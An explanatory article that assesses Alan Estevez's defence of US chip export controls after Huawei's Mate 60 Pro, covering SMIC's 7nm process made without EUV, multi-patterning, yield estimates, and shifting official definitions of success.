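# Alan Estevez on Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and the limits of chip controls

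## What was in the Mate 60 Pro, and why did it surprise Washington?

The Mate 60 Pro is a smartphone that China's Huawei released on 29 August 2023. Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed its main processor, the Kirin 9000S. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, made the chip on a 7-nanometre (7nm) process, a label for a generation of manufacturing rather than a measurement of the chip. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, had brought the same generation to market in 2018, so the Kirin 9000S was about five years behind the industry's most advanced chips. But it was more advanced than anything US export controls were meant to let SMIC make for Huawei.

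Alan Estevez was the official responsible for those controls. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, according to his official biography, the US Department of Commerce's *Alan F. Estevez*. From April 2022 to January 2025, he led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Estevez argued publicly that the controls had slowed China despite the phone's release. Members of Congress and some analysts thought the phone showed that the controls were failing. Judging between these views requires knowing what the controls covered and how SMIC was able to make the chip.

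### The controls in force in August 2023

Most of the rules predated Estevez. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. The BIS notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cited an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications. The listing had a large gap because it did not cover the many chips that American companies make outside the United States. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published soon after the phone's launch, describes Intel and Qualcomm continuing to sell to Huawei. Meanwhile, Huawei designed its own replacements with American software and hired foreign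 factories, which used American machines, to make them.

BIS targeted that arrangement in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In May, it applied the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs on US equipment (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*). Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier as a result. It could still buy other companies' foreign-made chips, and it stockpiled them until 17 August, when BIS extended the rule to those chips too (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, 2020).

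U.S. chip controls did real damage to Huawei's phone business. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* puts Huawei's phone shipments at 241 million in 2019 and 26 million in 2022. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 2019 figure includes the Honor brand, which Huawei later sold, but the company sold it largely to save its remaining chips for other products. Before the Mate 60 Pro, Huawei had last released a 5G phone in 2020.

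The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. BIS would decide on everything else case by case. Very little chipmaking equipment meets the "uniquely required" test. A machine that etches a 7nm chip can usually etch a 14nm chip too, and industry sources told CSIS that factories sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of their equipment between the two. A supplier could truthfully state in its application that the tool had other uses, and BIS frequently approved the sale. The rule did cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, but those come from a Dutch company, ASML.

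Some people saw this coming. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), reminded Estevez in a letter that he had warned in December 2020 that the limit might produce few restrictions on SMIC, if any. (McCaul's letter gives the phrase as "uniquely capable", a paraphrase that has stuck; the rule has "uniquely required".)

The Entity List is a licensing system, and for a long time BIS granted licences freely. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's, according to Reuters figures that CSIS quotes. McCaul said BIS refused under 1 per cent of SMIC applications over six months. Actual shipments may have been smaller than the licences permitted, but even a modest fraction would amount to billions of dollars of goods. BIS grew stricter later. Industry sources told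 CSIS that after August 2021 it typically denied applications for SMIC's most advanced plants, and Harjani (2023), in *China's Chip Industry*, dates the end of approvals for Huawei to January 2023.

The last big set of rules was Estevez's own, issued on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from naming companies to restricting a whole country. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) limited China's access to advanced AI chips and to the tools for making its own advanced chips. For processors, the threshold was 14 or 16nm. Licence applications to supply a Chinese-owned factory working at or below that level faced a presumption of denial, and Americans needed a licence to help it. CSIS describes the aim as pushing Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14nm by denying the advanced lines parts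 and maintenance as well as new machines.

Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the same equipment, were slower to impose controls. Japan's took effect in late July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September, after the phone went on sale. The Dutch controls also let companies complete licensed deliveries until 1 January 2024.

### The launch and the teardown

Huawei did not advertise the phone. It began selling the Mate 60 Pro online for 6,999 yuan two weeks before its planned release on 12 September, and several employees said the launch surprised them too, according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Estevez's superior, was visiting China at the time. *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, pointed to the coincidence and called the phone proof that the American crackdown had failed.

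The phone's published specifications mentioned satellite calls but not the processor's power. Buyers ran speed tests and found that it downloaded data as fast as 5G phones, which Huawei was not supposed to be able to build. TechInsights, an electronics teardown firm with a laboratory in Ottawa, then took one apart.

TechInsights' analysts found a chip of 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent larger than the older Kirin 9000, with features that identified SMIC as the manufacturer. To identify the process, they measured the spacing of the chip's smallest repeating structures, including the transistor gates, the thin fins that carry current through each transistor, and the lowest layers of wiring. Early measurements showed features smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those of the 5nm chips the firm had examined. Further measurements fitted 7nm, and TechInsights named the process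 as N+2, SMIC's second version of 7nm. Reuters had the report by Monday 4 September, six days after the phone went on sale (*Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough*, 2023). TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* reports a radio test that confirmed the phone could use 5G.

The phone relied partly on foreign technology. Its memory chips came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei and was investigating how Huawei got them. CSIS thinks it highly likely that HiSilicon designed the processor with American software, most likely a pirated copy. Huawei did not announce its own design tools until March 2023, and those were only for 14nm chips.

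### How to make a 7nm chip without EUV

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, a developer washes part of the film away, and etching cuts the pattern into the layer beneath. How fine the pattern can be depends mainly on the wavelength of the light, by a standard formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a machine can print, which is half the distance from one line to the next, equals k₁λ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so the lines must be at least about 80 nanometres apart. The tightest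 wiring on a 7nm chip needs a spacing of roughly 40 nanometres, and the fins need even less.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a weaker lens (an NA of 0.33), the same calculation gives a half-pitch of about 11 nanometres. Working factories do not get that close to the limit, but one exposure is still enough for a 7nm layer. ASML is the only company that makes complete EUV machines, and it has not sold any to China. The Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government on this in early 2020.

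SMIC therefore had to use DUV machines and print the critical layers in several passes, a technique known as multi-patterning. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Print every second line, at the 80-nanometre spacing that the machine can manage.
2. Etch those lines into a hard layer that will hold them in place.
3. Coat the wafer again, shift the pattern sideways by 40 nanometres, and print the missing lines in the gaps.
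4. Etch again, which leaves lines at a 40-nanometre spacing.

Another version uses chemistry in place of the second exposure. The factory deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two walls in its place. Doing this twice turns one line into four. TSMC and Samsung had already used this kind of quadruple patterning to make 7nm chips on DUV machines in 2018 and 2019, according to EIS's *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022), a trade report.

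Each extra pass adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and may tie up a lithography machine that could be printing another wafer. Each new pattern must also land within a few nanometres of the last one, or the circuit fails. Small losses compound. If every pass spared 99 per cent of the chips on a wafer (an invented figure), ten passes would leave 90 per cent of them working and forty would leave 67. The factory spends the same on the wafer either way, so a lower yield, or share of working chips, makes each good chip more expensive. TSMC later brought EUV into its own 7nm production. Because of the added cost, CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* doubted that SMIC could make chips like the Kirin 9000S widely at a profit. But a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay for unprofitable production.

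### The machines SMIC already had

Multi-patterning takes a lot of DUV capacity, and SMIC had been buying DUV machines for years. ASML (2021) disclosed that SMIC had placed orders worth $1.2 billion between March 2020 and March 2021, under a January 2018 DUV agreement that the two companies had just extended to the end of 2021. The United States added SMIC to the Entity List during those twelve months. The listing made little difference to the trade because, according to ASML's finance chief, the company could ship DUV machines from the Netherlands to Chinese customers without an American licence (CnTechPost, *SMIC said to have access to almost all types of ASML lithography*, 2021). Only parts or systems sent directly from the United States would need one.

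Lithography is only one stage of chipmaking, and SMIC relied heavily on American suppliers for the others. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2024) named Applied Materials and Lam Research, alongside ASML, as sources of the equipment used to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor. SMIC had been selling 14nm chips since 2019, and much of the equipment for 14nm also works for 7nm, so CSIS concludes that SMIC already had nearly everything it needed for 7nm. SMIC kept buying equipment both before and after it was added to the Entity List, and may also have stockpiled a large supply of spare parts.

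The October 2022 rules could cut off American parts and servicing for SMIC's advanced plants, but SMIC kept the machines it had already installed, and other countries were still selling equipment to China. According to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS, China's imports of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023. It is much less clear whether SMIC also obtained American goods illegally. One industry source told CSIS that the diversion of parts and materials was "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false.

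### What was new about the phone

SMIC's 7nm process was publicly known by August 2023. TechInsights had found it in a Bitcoin mining chip more than a year earlier (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*), and EIS reported in July 2022 that SMIC had been shipping the chip for a year. So SMIC was selling 7nm chips before Estevez's October 2022 rules.

It was reasonable to discount that mining chip. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that its fins were further apart than those of TSMC's 10nm process and that two other key spacings only matched that process. TechInsights itself called the chip a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to a true 7nm process. Mining chips are also comparatively easy to make because they lack the dense on-chip memory (SRAM) that a phone processor needs. The Kirin 9000S had that memory and a 5G modem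 on the same piece of silicon. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* called it the first commercial chip the firm had identified that a Chinese foundry had made at this level without EUV and that could support a complete system of this kind.

The scale was also surprising. CSIS reported that Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chips. TechInsights, writing before it had finished its teardown, forecast only 5 to 6 million for the whole Mate 60 family over about two years. The figures differ widely, but even the lower one would require more chips than a laboratory line could make.

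There had been some warning even of this. Research firms told Reuters in July 2023 that they expected Huawei to return to 5G phones by the end of the year, using chips from SMIC, and SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. CSIS found Washington's surprise harder to explain than the chip, and wondered whether good intelligence was failing to reach the people in charge. On 6 September, two days after Reuters reported the teardown, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan declined to comment until the government knew more about the chip's "character and composition". A group of Republicans in Congress wrote to the Commerce Department's leaders that the phone left them "extremely troubled and perplexed".

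## What did Estevez say about the phone, and what did he count as success?

Estevez responded to the Mate 60 Pro by saying that export controls exist to slow China down and raise its costs, and that they were working by this measure. He held that view from the phone's release until well after he left office. But ten months before the release, he had sometimes described the aim in stronger terms, so the order of his statements matters.

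### The aims Estevez stated before the phone

On 27 October 2022, twenty days after BIS issued its rules on China's chip industry, Estevez explained them at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), contains two descriptions of the aim that do not fit together easily. In his opening remarks he seemed to describe prevention, saying that the limits on parts for chipmaking tools were "precluding them from advancing to the most advanced levels for semiconductors". Later, when an audience member asked whether the rules might push China to build its own industry more effectively, he spoke of delay. He said he would not "discount Chinese ingenuity", but BIS had cut off American components to slow the process, and "we've slowed them down enough".

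He also said that the United States had given up trying to stay two generations ahead of China and was "now just trying to keep ahead". He was paraphrasing Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, and probably meant that two generations were no longer enough, rather than that any lead, however small, would be a success. In June 2026 Estevez told The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, that the goal had been "to sustain as big a gap as we could".

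Estevez's most relevant remark for the phone came while he was describing the controls he wanted from allied countries. He said he was "realistic" that a tool for older and coarser chips "can be used over and over and over", though not at scale. He seems to have meant something like the repeated patterning that SMIC used for the Kirin 9000S. If so, the official in charge of the controls had publicly accepted, well before the launch, that SMIC could make advanced chips on older machines. He doubted that anyone could do it in volume.

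### How Estevez defended the controls after the phone

The Commerce Department first responded in September 2023, when a spokesperson said the restrictions in place since 2019 had "knocked Huawei down", according to *All Eyes on Phones*, a report in the trade newsletter WTTL. Estevez made his own case over the following sixteen months, adding to it at almost every appearance.

In October 2023 he argued that SMIC's machines would wear out. He told reporters in Tokyo, on the sidelines of an annual US-Japan conference called the Mount Fuji Dialogue, that the controls covered components as well as machines. "Those machines will break down at some point or another," he said, according to a Bloomberg report published in the Taipei Times as *Export curbs will impede China, a US official says* (2023). He made the comments on 20 or 21 October. BIS's text of his speech at the conference, *Remarks as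 Prepared for Delivery by Under Secretary Estevez* (2023), is dated 21 October.

The mechanism is plausible, since the rules could deny SMIC parts for the tools it already owned, but the prediction has no date. When Estevez made it, ASML was still shipping advanced DUV machines to China, though the Taipei Times reported that those shipments and ASML's support would largely end in 2024. Estevez also did not think the controls would stop all maintenance. He told The Wire China in 2026 that Chinese firms could do routine servicing themselves, and that he had cared more about stopping major repairs.

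Estevez repeated the point before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 March 2024, saying that SMIC's older tools "will ossify over time". He also said that SMIC was using a "low yield process" that "certainly would not be viable" for a commercial company. Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* covers the exchange.

Profit is an odd test for a programme that the state can subsidise and that worries Washington because of its military uses. Low yield does matter, though, because it limits output. Suppose one factory gets 30 working chips from a wafer and another gets 90 (invented figures). The first needs three times as many wafers, and three times as much machine time, to make the same number of chips. If the controls also limit the number of machines, China cannot make up the difference with money alone. So Estevez's point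 is a good guide to how many chips China can make, but not to whether it will keep making them.

Estevez gave his best-known verdict on the phone at the Aspen Security Forum on 16 July 2024. Demetri Sevastopulo of the *Financial Times* asked him whether China had surprised the United States, or whether he had expected Huawei to manage something like this when the controls were imposed. Estevez did not choose between the two. According to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024), he said the phone's chip was "not as good as the chip" in Huawei's 2019 phone. "I'll take that as a success nonetheless," he said. He added that China was doing things that were "not economically viable" and that the state was paying for them.

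Comparing the chip with Huawei's own earlier one is a reasonable way to measure what Huawei lost, but that loss came mainly from the 2020 rule that cut it off from TSMC, two years before Estevez took office. The comparison is much less useful for judging his own rules of October 2022, which were supposed to hold back Chinese manufacturing. The Kirin 9000S may have been a step backwards for Huawei, but it was an advance for SMIC, which went from making a simple mining chip to making a complete phone processor.

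Estevez also told the Aspen audience that the phone was "not that concerning to me" compared with the AI chips that Huawei could make. He called the Ascend 910B "a decent AI chip", though not quite as good as Nvidia's A100, and said that Huawei was making it "through brute force". He had already named AI chips and supercomputers as the main targets in October 2022. In Tokyo, he described the controls as covering "select advanced technologies that have strategic applications", according to Export Compliance Daily's *In Japan, BIS Leader Stresses Targeted, Collaborative Export Controls* (2023).

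The phone still mattered for AI because a factory that can make a 7nm phone processor has learned much of what it needs to make a 7nm AI chip. At the March hearing, Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, had called 7nm chips the "gateway" to artificial intelligence. Estevez had said in Tokyo that China's possible military use of 7nm technology was "absolutely" a concern. By his priorities, Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip was a more serious problem than the Mate 60 Pro.

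Estevez gave his fullest account of what controls can do at CSIS on 14 January 2025, in his last days in office. (The transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2024), misprints the year.) He said export controls were "a hurdle" and "not going to be a dead stop". He said China would eventually develop advanced AI models, and the United States had to keep innovating to stay ahead. He had been blunter in an undated talk at Georgetown University, which WTTL's *Estevez at CSET* excerpts, saying that stopping China's military modernisation was "pretty much an impossibility" and that what China lost to the controls was "time and it's money".

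### What Raimondo and Kendler said

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for BIS's licensing, had called Huawei's new chip worse than its old one seven months before Estevez did so at Aspen. On 12 December 2023, she told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that the chip had "poorer performance than what they had years ago" and questioned its yield, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*.

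In the written testimony *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2023) gave other evidence that the controls were working. Kendler wrote that China's only maker of lithography machines had made no major advance beyond 90nm equipment, and that SMIC had removed 14nm manufacturing from the list of services on its website. The website change is weak evidence, because SMIC was making 7nm chips for Huawei at the time and may well have removed the entry to be discreet about what it could do.

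Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo changed her tone several times. On 19 September 2023 she told the House Science Committee that the phone had left her "upset", but that the government had "no evidence they can produce 7 nanometers at scale" (Washington Examiner, *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*, 2023). Two weeks later, at a Senate hearing, she called reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" and said that her department needed "different tools" (Lim, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, 2023). In December she promised the "strongest action possible" (Xie, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*, 2023).

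By April 2024 Raimondo had come to see the phone as good news. BusinessWorld's *US commerce secretary downplays chip in advanced Huawei phone* quotes her as telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the controls "are working because that chip is not nearly as good". She was comparing the chip with American ones, whereas Kendler and Estevez compared it with Huawei's older ones. The two comparisons can give different results, because Huawei could overtake its own chips of 2019 or 2020 and still fall further behind the leading companies.

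In December 2024, Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that federal investment in American chipmaking "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). At CSIS the next month, Estevez took an audience question about whether his boss had called his strategy foolish. He replied that she had been arguing for investment at home, and that nobody advocated more strongly for BIS to get more resources.

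*US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Raimondo described the controls as "speed bumps", which is close to Estevez's "hurdle". They agreed that the controls could only buy time, but Raimondo seems to have valued that time less, since Estevez was still calling the controls "absolutely necessary".

### Did the definition of success change?

Estevez's account of success changed somewhat. It included delay from the start, so he did not invent that goal to explain away the phone. But he stopped using the word "precluding", and by 2025 he was ruling out a "dead stop" as unrealistic.

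Estevez's view of how many chips China could make changed more clearly. In 2022 he had said that repeated use of older tools would not work at scale, and Raimondo relied on the same assumption after the phone's launch. By January 2025 he was telling CSIS that a subsidised Chinese factory using multi-patterning could "produce a lot of chips at low yields". He gave this as a reason for BIS's new rules of December 2024, but in doing so he also conceded that the earlier assumption had been too optimistic.

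Companies also had trouble working out the goal of the controls. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) reported that their confusion peaked after Raimondo said in December 2023 that the controls on AI chips were meant to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". Thirteen months later, Estevez said that the controls realistically would not stop China from developing them.

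Much of Estevez's case would be difficult to prove wrong. Nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced without the controls, so nobody can know whether they slowed it down. If SMIC improves, a defender of the controls can reply that it would have improved sooner without them. The forecast that machines would break down "at some point or another" is also hard to disprove, because it gives no date. To make his case testable, Estevez could have said in advance how many years SMIC would trail TSMC, or how many AI chips China would be able to make in a year. He gave no such figure at CNAS or at Aspen. In its February 2026 policy memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the think tank IST was still asking how the government should measure success.

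Some of what he said can be tested, though. He compared Huawei's phone chip with a fixed standard, its predecessor, and said it was worse. Huawei could refute that by building a better one. Estevez also admitted one mistake. BIS "had the parameter wrong" in its 2022 limit on AI chips, he said at CSIS, and had to rewrite it a year later.

### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

A common objection is that the controls backfired by giving Chinese companies a reason to replace American technology and a captive market for the replacements. *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* (2023) made that case in The Strategist, an Australian policy site, three months after the phone's launch. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues more generally that the controls "induced China to accelerate" its drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

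Estevez replied that China had chosen this course long before the export controls. Under its Made in China 2025 plan, which dates from 2015, it already aimed to master advanced industries. He told CSIS in January 2025 that the controls probably irked Chinese leaders, but that the drive had "nothing to do with export controls". Gregory Allen, his interviewer, added in support that China had built up its electric vehicle industry even though the United States had put no export controls on electric vehicles. Estevez gave The Wire China the same answer in 2026.

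Estevez's reply shows that China wanted self-reliance before the controls, but the controls may still have changed the pace. A government can want self-reliance for years while its companies keep buying the best foreign products. TSMC made Huawei's best chips until the United States stopped it, and it is hard to see why Huawei would otherwise have moved its main phone processor to SMIC's older and less efficient process. Allen's article on the phone for CSIS describes Chinese chipmakers' campaigns to remove American technology as a response to US controls. The memory maker YMTC put about 800 staff on its campaign.

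Estevez overstated his case when he said that "really nothing" BIS did was speeding China up, and he cited classified reports that outsiders cannot check. He did not need to go that far, because controls can make Chinese companies try harder and still leave them further behind, if they take away more in tools and parts than the extra effort gains. He had given a version of this answer in 2022, when he said that BIS had blocked American components to slow China's toolmakers. In December 2024 BIS put about 120 of those toolmakers on the Entity List. Judging whether the losses outweighed the gains requires looking at the evidence from SMIC's factories.

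### Estevez's view in 2026

By June 2026, Estevez was describing the controls as inherently temporary. He told The Wire China that their value would "degrade over time" and that they "are good until the Chinese can produce something as good", after which there would be no point in having them. He had made a similar point at CNAS in 2022, saying that stopping an American company from selling a product that was "ubiquitous in the world" achieved nothing.

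This is sensible advice about when to drop a control, but it is too generous as a test of whether the control worked. A control counts as working if China cannot yet build the equivalent, and as having run its course if China can. It would therefore pass whether it delayed China by ten days or ten years.

Estevez thought China was still well short of that point, though he noted that he no longer saw the information he had seen at BIS. He said Chinese companies had not reached parity on advanced chips and "definitely not on the equipment". To make up for weaker chips, they had to link more of them together, which cost more and used more power. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, he had told the trade publication *Inside U.S. Trade* in January that China was "a couple of generations behind", partly because of the controls on tools.

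That is why he objected to selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. On 13 January 2026 BIS eased its policy on licences for the H200 and comparable chips (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). "It's not something I would have done," Estevez told The Wire China. The H200 was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn", and China could not make an equivalent, so by his rule the control still had value. He also rejected the industry's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. He said Chinese companies would buy the chips only until they could make their own, and would then undercut the market.

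Few of the chips seem to have reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who now leads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). China was also holding them back. Its customs officials said in January that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders, CSIS reports. This partly supports Estevez's reply on self-reliance, since China turned down American chips it could have bought. But by 2026, seven years of controls had also given China reason not to rely on American suppliers.

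## Was Estevez right that the controls had slowed Huawei and SMIC?

Within two weeks of the phone's launch, analysts were arguing about whether the controls had slowed Huawei and SMIC. Chinese state media had already declared the sanctions a failure, and CSIS quotes one editorial as saying that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". On 12 September, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) of SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm, wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls "are failing" and that SMIC's 7nm process was good enough for high-volume production.

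Their case rested mainly on equipment. ASML could still sell and service the 1980i in China, and TSMC had used that DUV machine to make more than 100,000 7nm wafers a month. They also thought that SMIC was ordering other tools for 28nm production and diverting them to 7nm. Dylan Patel repeated the argument a few days later in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, where he appeared with Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge. Patel compared the rules to removing one piece from a jigsaw puzzle. He said China could make one missing piece itself but not a hundred. O'Laughlin added that SMIC had managed a process that had delayed Intel for years.

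Gregory Allen of CSIS accepted much of this. He agreed that the October 2022 rules had failed to push SMIC back to older chips and that SMIC had instead advanced. But he thought that controls could miss some of their aims without being useless, and he noted that the Japanese and Dutch rules had barely started. Allen's framing is more useful for judging Estevez, who had accepted that SMIC could make some advanced chips but claimed that they would be worse, scarcer and later than without the controls.

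Patel and colleagues also made forecasts with numbers and dates, which Estevez had not. They expected SMIC to easily reach 30,000 7nm wafers a month, enough for over 10 million working large AI chips a year even if half of those made were defective. They also expected a true 5nm chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026, "if nothing changes with current restrictions".

### Was the Kirin 9000S worse than Huawei's 2019 chip?

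Estevez was probably wrong that the Mate 60 Pro's chip was not as good as Huawei's 2019 chip, although it was worse in some ways than the 2020 one. TSMC made Huawei's best 2019 processor, the Kirin 990 5G, on a 7nm process, and the 2020 Kirin 9000 on a 5nm process.

Patel and colleagues reviewed a variety of tests and concluded that the Kirin 9000S matched two Qualcomm chips, the Snapdragon 888 and the 8 Gen 1, in speed and power use. The Snapdragon 888 came out at the end of 2020, a generation after Huawei's Kirin 990 5G. CSIS judged the Kirin 9000S at least equal to the best Western-designed phone chips of the 7nm generation, and often better. These comparisons are indirect because they use rivals' chips rather than Huawei's earlier ones. But a chip that kept up with Qualcomm's flagship of late 2020 is unlikely to be slower than Huawei's own from 2019.

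The Kirin 9000S compares less well with Huawei's own Kirin 9000 from 2020. The two chips are almost the same size, but SMIC's process fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre. SemiAnalysis took apart a later Huawei chip in June 2026, and the measurements that Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* imply a density of about 93 million transistors per square millimetre for the process behind the Kirin 9000S. The figure for TSMC's 5nm process, which made the Kirin 9000, is about 138 million. Huawei's designers therefore had roughly two-thirds as many transistors to work with in 2023 as in 2020. They seem to have saved some space by cutting the AI section of the chip from three cores to two.

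Kendler's claim is therefore safer than Estevez's, since she said only that the chip performed worse than what Huawei had "years ago". Neither claim stayed true of Huawei's newest chips for long. By late 2025 Huawei was selling the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner found similar in performance to Android flagships from three years earlier. That makes it faster than anything Huawei sold in 2019 or 2020.

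### How low was SMIC's yield?

Estimates of SMIC's yield in 2023 varied widely. Some commentators put it at 10 per cent, which Patel and colleagues called nonsense. Industry sources told CSIS that it was roughly 50 per cent, compared with the 76 per cent TSMC had reached early in its 7nm production. Patel and colleagues had heard a figure of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around twice TSMC's rate on its 5nm and 6nm processes, but admitted that this was hearsay. They also noted that the transistors and wiring looked clean in TechInsights' images. Phones performed much like one another in online tests, they added, whereas a poor process tends to produce chips that vary.

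A yield figure means little without the size of the chip. Suppose that defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D in each square centimetre. A chip of area A will then catch D × A of them on average, and its chance of catching none is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

If 20 per cent of large AI chips with an area of 6.7 square centimetres work, D must be about 0.24, because e^(−0.24 × 6.7) is 0.20. The Kirin 9000S, at 1.07 square centimetres, made on the same machines with the same D, would have a yield of e^(−0.24 × 1.07), or 77 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

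| Starting figure | Defects per cm² | Yield of the phone chip | Yield of the large AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of phone chips work | 2.15 | 10% | almost nil |
| 50% of phone chips work | 0.65 | 50% | 1% |
| 20% of AI chips work | 0.24 | 77% | 20% |
| 0.14 defects per cm² | 0.14 | 86% | 39% |

True yields for AI chips should be somewhat better than this crude formula predicts, because real defects cluster and a manufacturer can switch off the faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest. Some chips also work but run too slowly to sell, which is a separate loss. Even so, the first row looks wrong, since a process that bad could not have produced AI chips at all. The second looks doubtful for the same reason, unless much of the loss came from something other than random defects.

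Better evidence came in autumn 2025 from Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and so was partly judging his own side's work. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he assumed yields of 10 to 30 per cent for Huawei's AI chips and called the upper figure generous. By the formula, that range corresponds to phone-chip yields of about 70 to 80 per cent. So both men could have been right, Estevez that SMIC's yields were low for the AI chips he cared about and Patel that they were decent for phone chips.

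The difference in output is larger still, because fewer big chips fit on a wafer. CSIS counts about 550 Kirin chips to a wafer, of which about 425 would work at a 77 per cent yield. The same wafer has room for about 80 of the large AI chips, of which 16 would work. Huawei can therefore sell tens of millions of phones and still run short of AI chips. McGuire puts its output of phone chips at more than 50 million a year. By the second quarter of 2026 Huawei was the largest phone seller in China, with 22.6 per cent of the market, according to IDC figures in Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Raimondo's assurance in 2023 that there was no evidence of 7nm production "at scale" was soon out of date.

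### Did SMIC's tools "ossify"?

For about two years, it looked as if the controls might have slowed Huawei and SMIC. Huawei's next flagship phones, the Pura 70 of April 2024 and the Mate 70 of that November, had new processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. SMIC made both with N+2, the same 7nm process it had used for the Kirin 9000S, and was not yet selling Huawei anything finer.

Huawei released the Mate 80 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that its Kirin 9030 chip was made with a new process, N+3, which the firm described as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm process. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process for which TSMC could use EUV. SMIC had to use quadruple patterning to print the tightest wiring, while TSMC needed only double patterning. If Estevez meant that ageing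 machines would make SMIC's process worse, he was wrong, because SMIC was printing finer patterns with the same type of machine.

Ahmad and Wagner found, though, that the chip's main core used 4.5 watts to do less than one of Apple's low-power cores did with one watt. Both Huawei's design and the manufacturing process contributed to that gap. The two also estimated that one more generation on DUV machines could match the density of TSMC's 5nm, but expected it to take longer and cost more than the last one.

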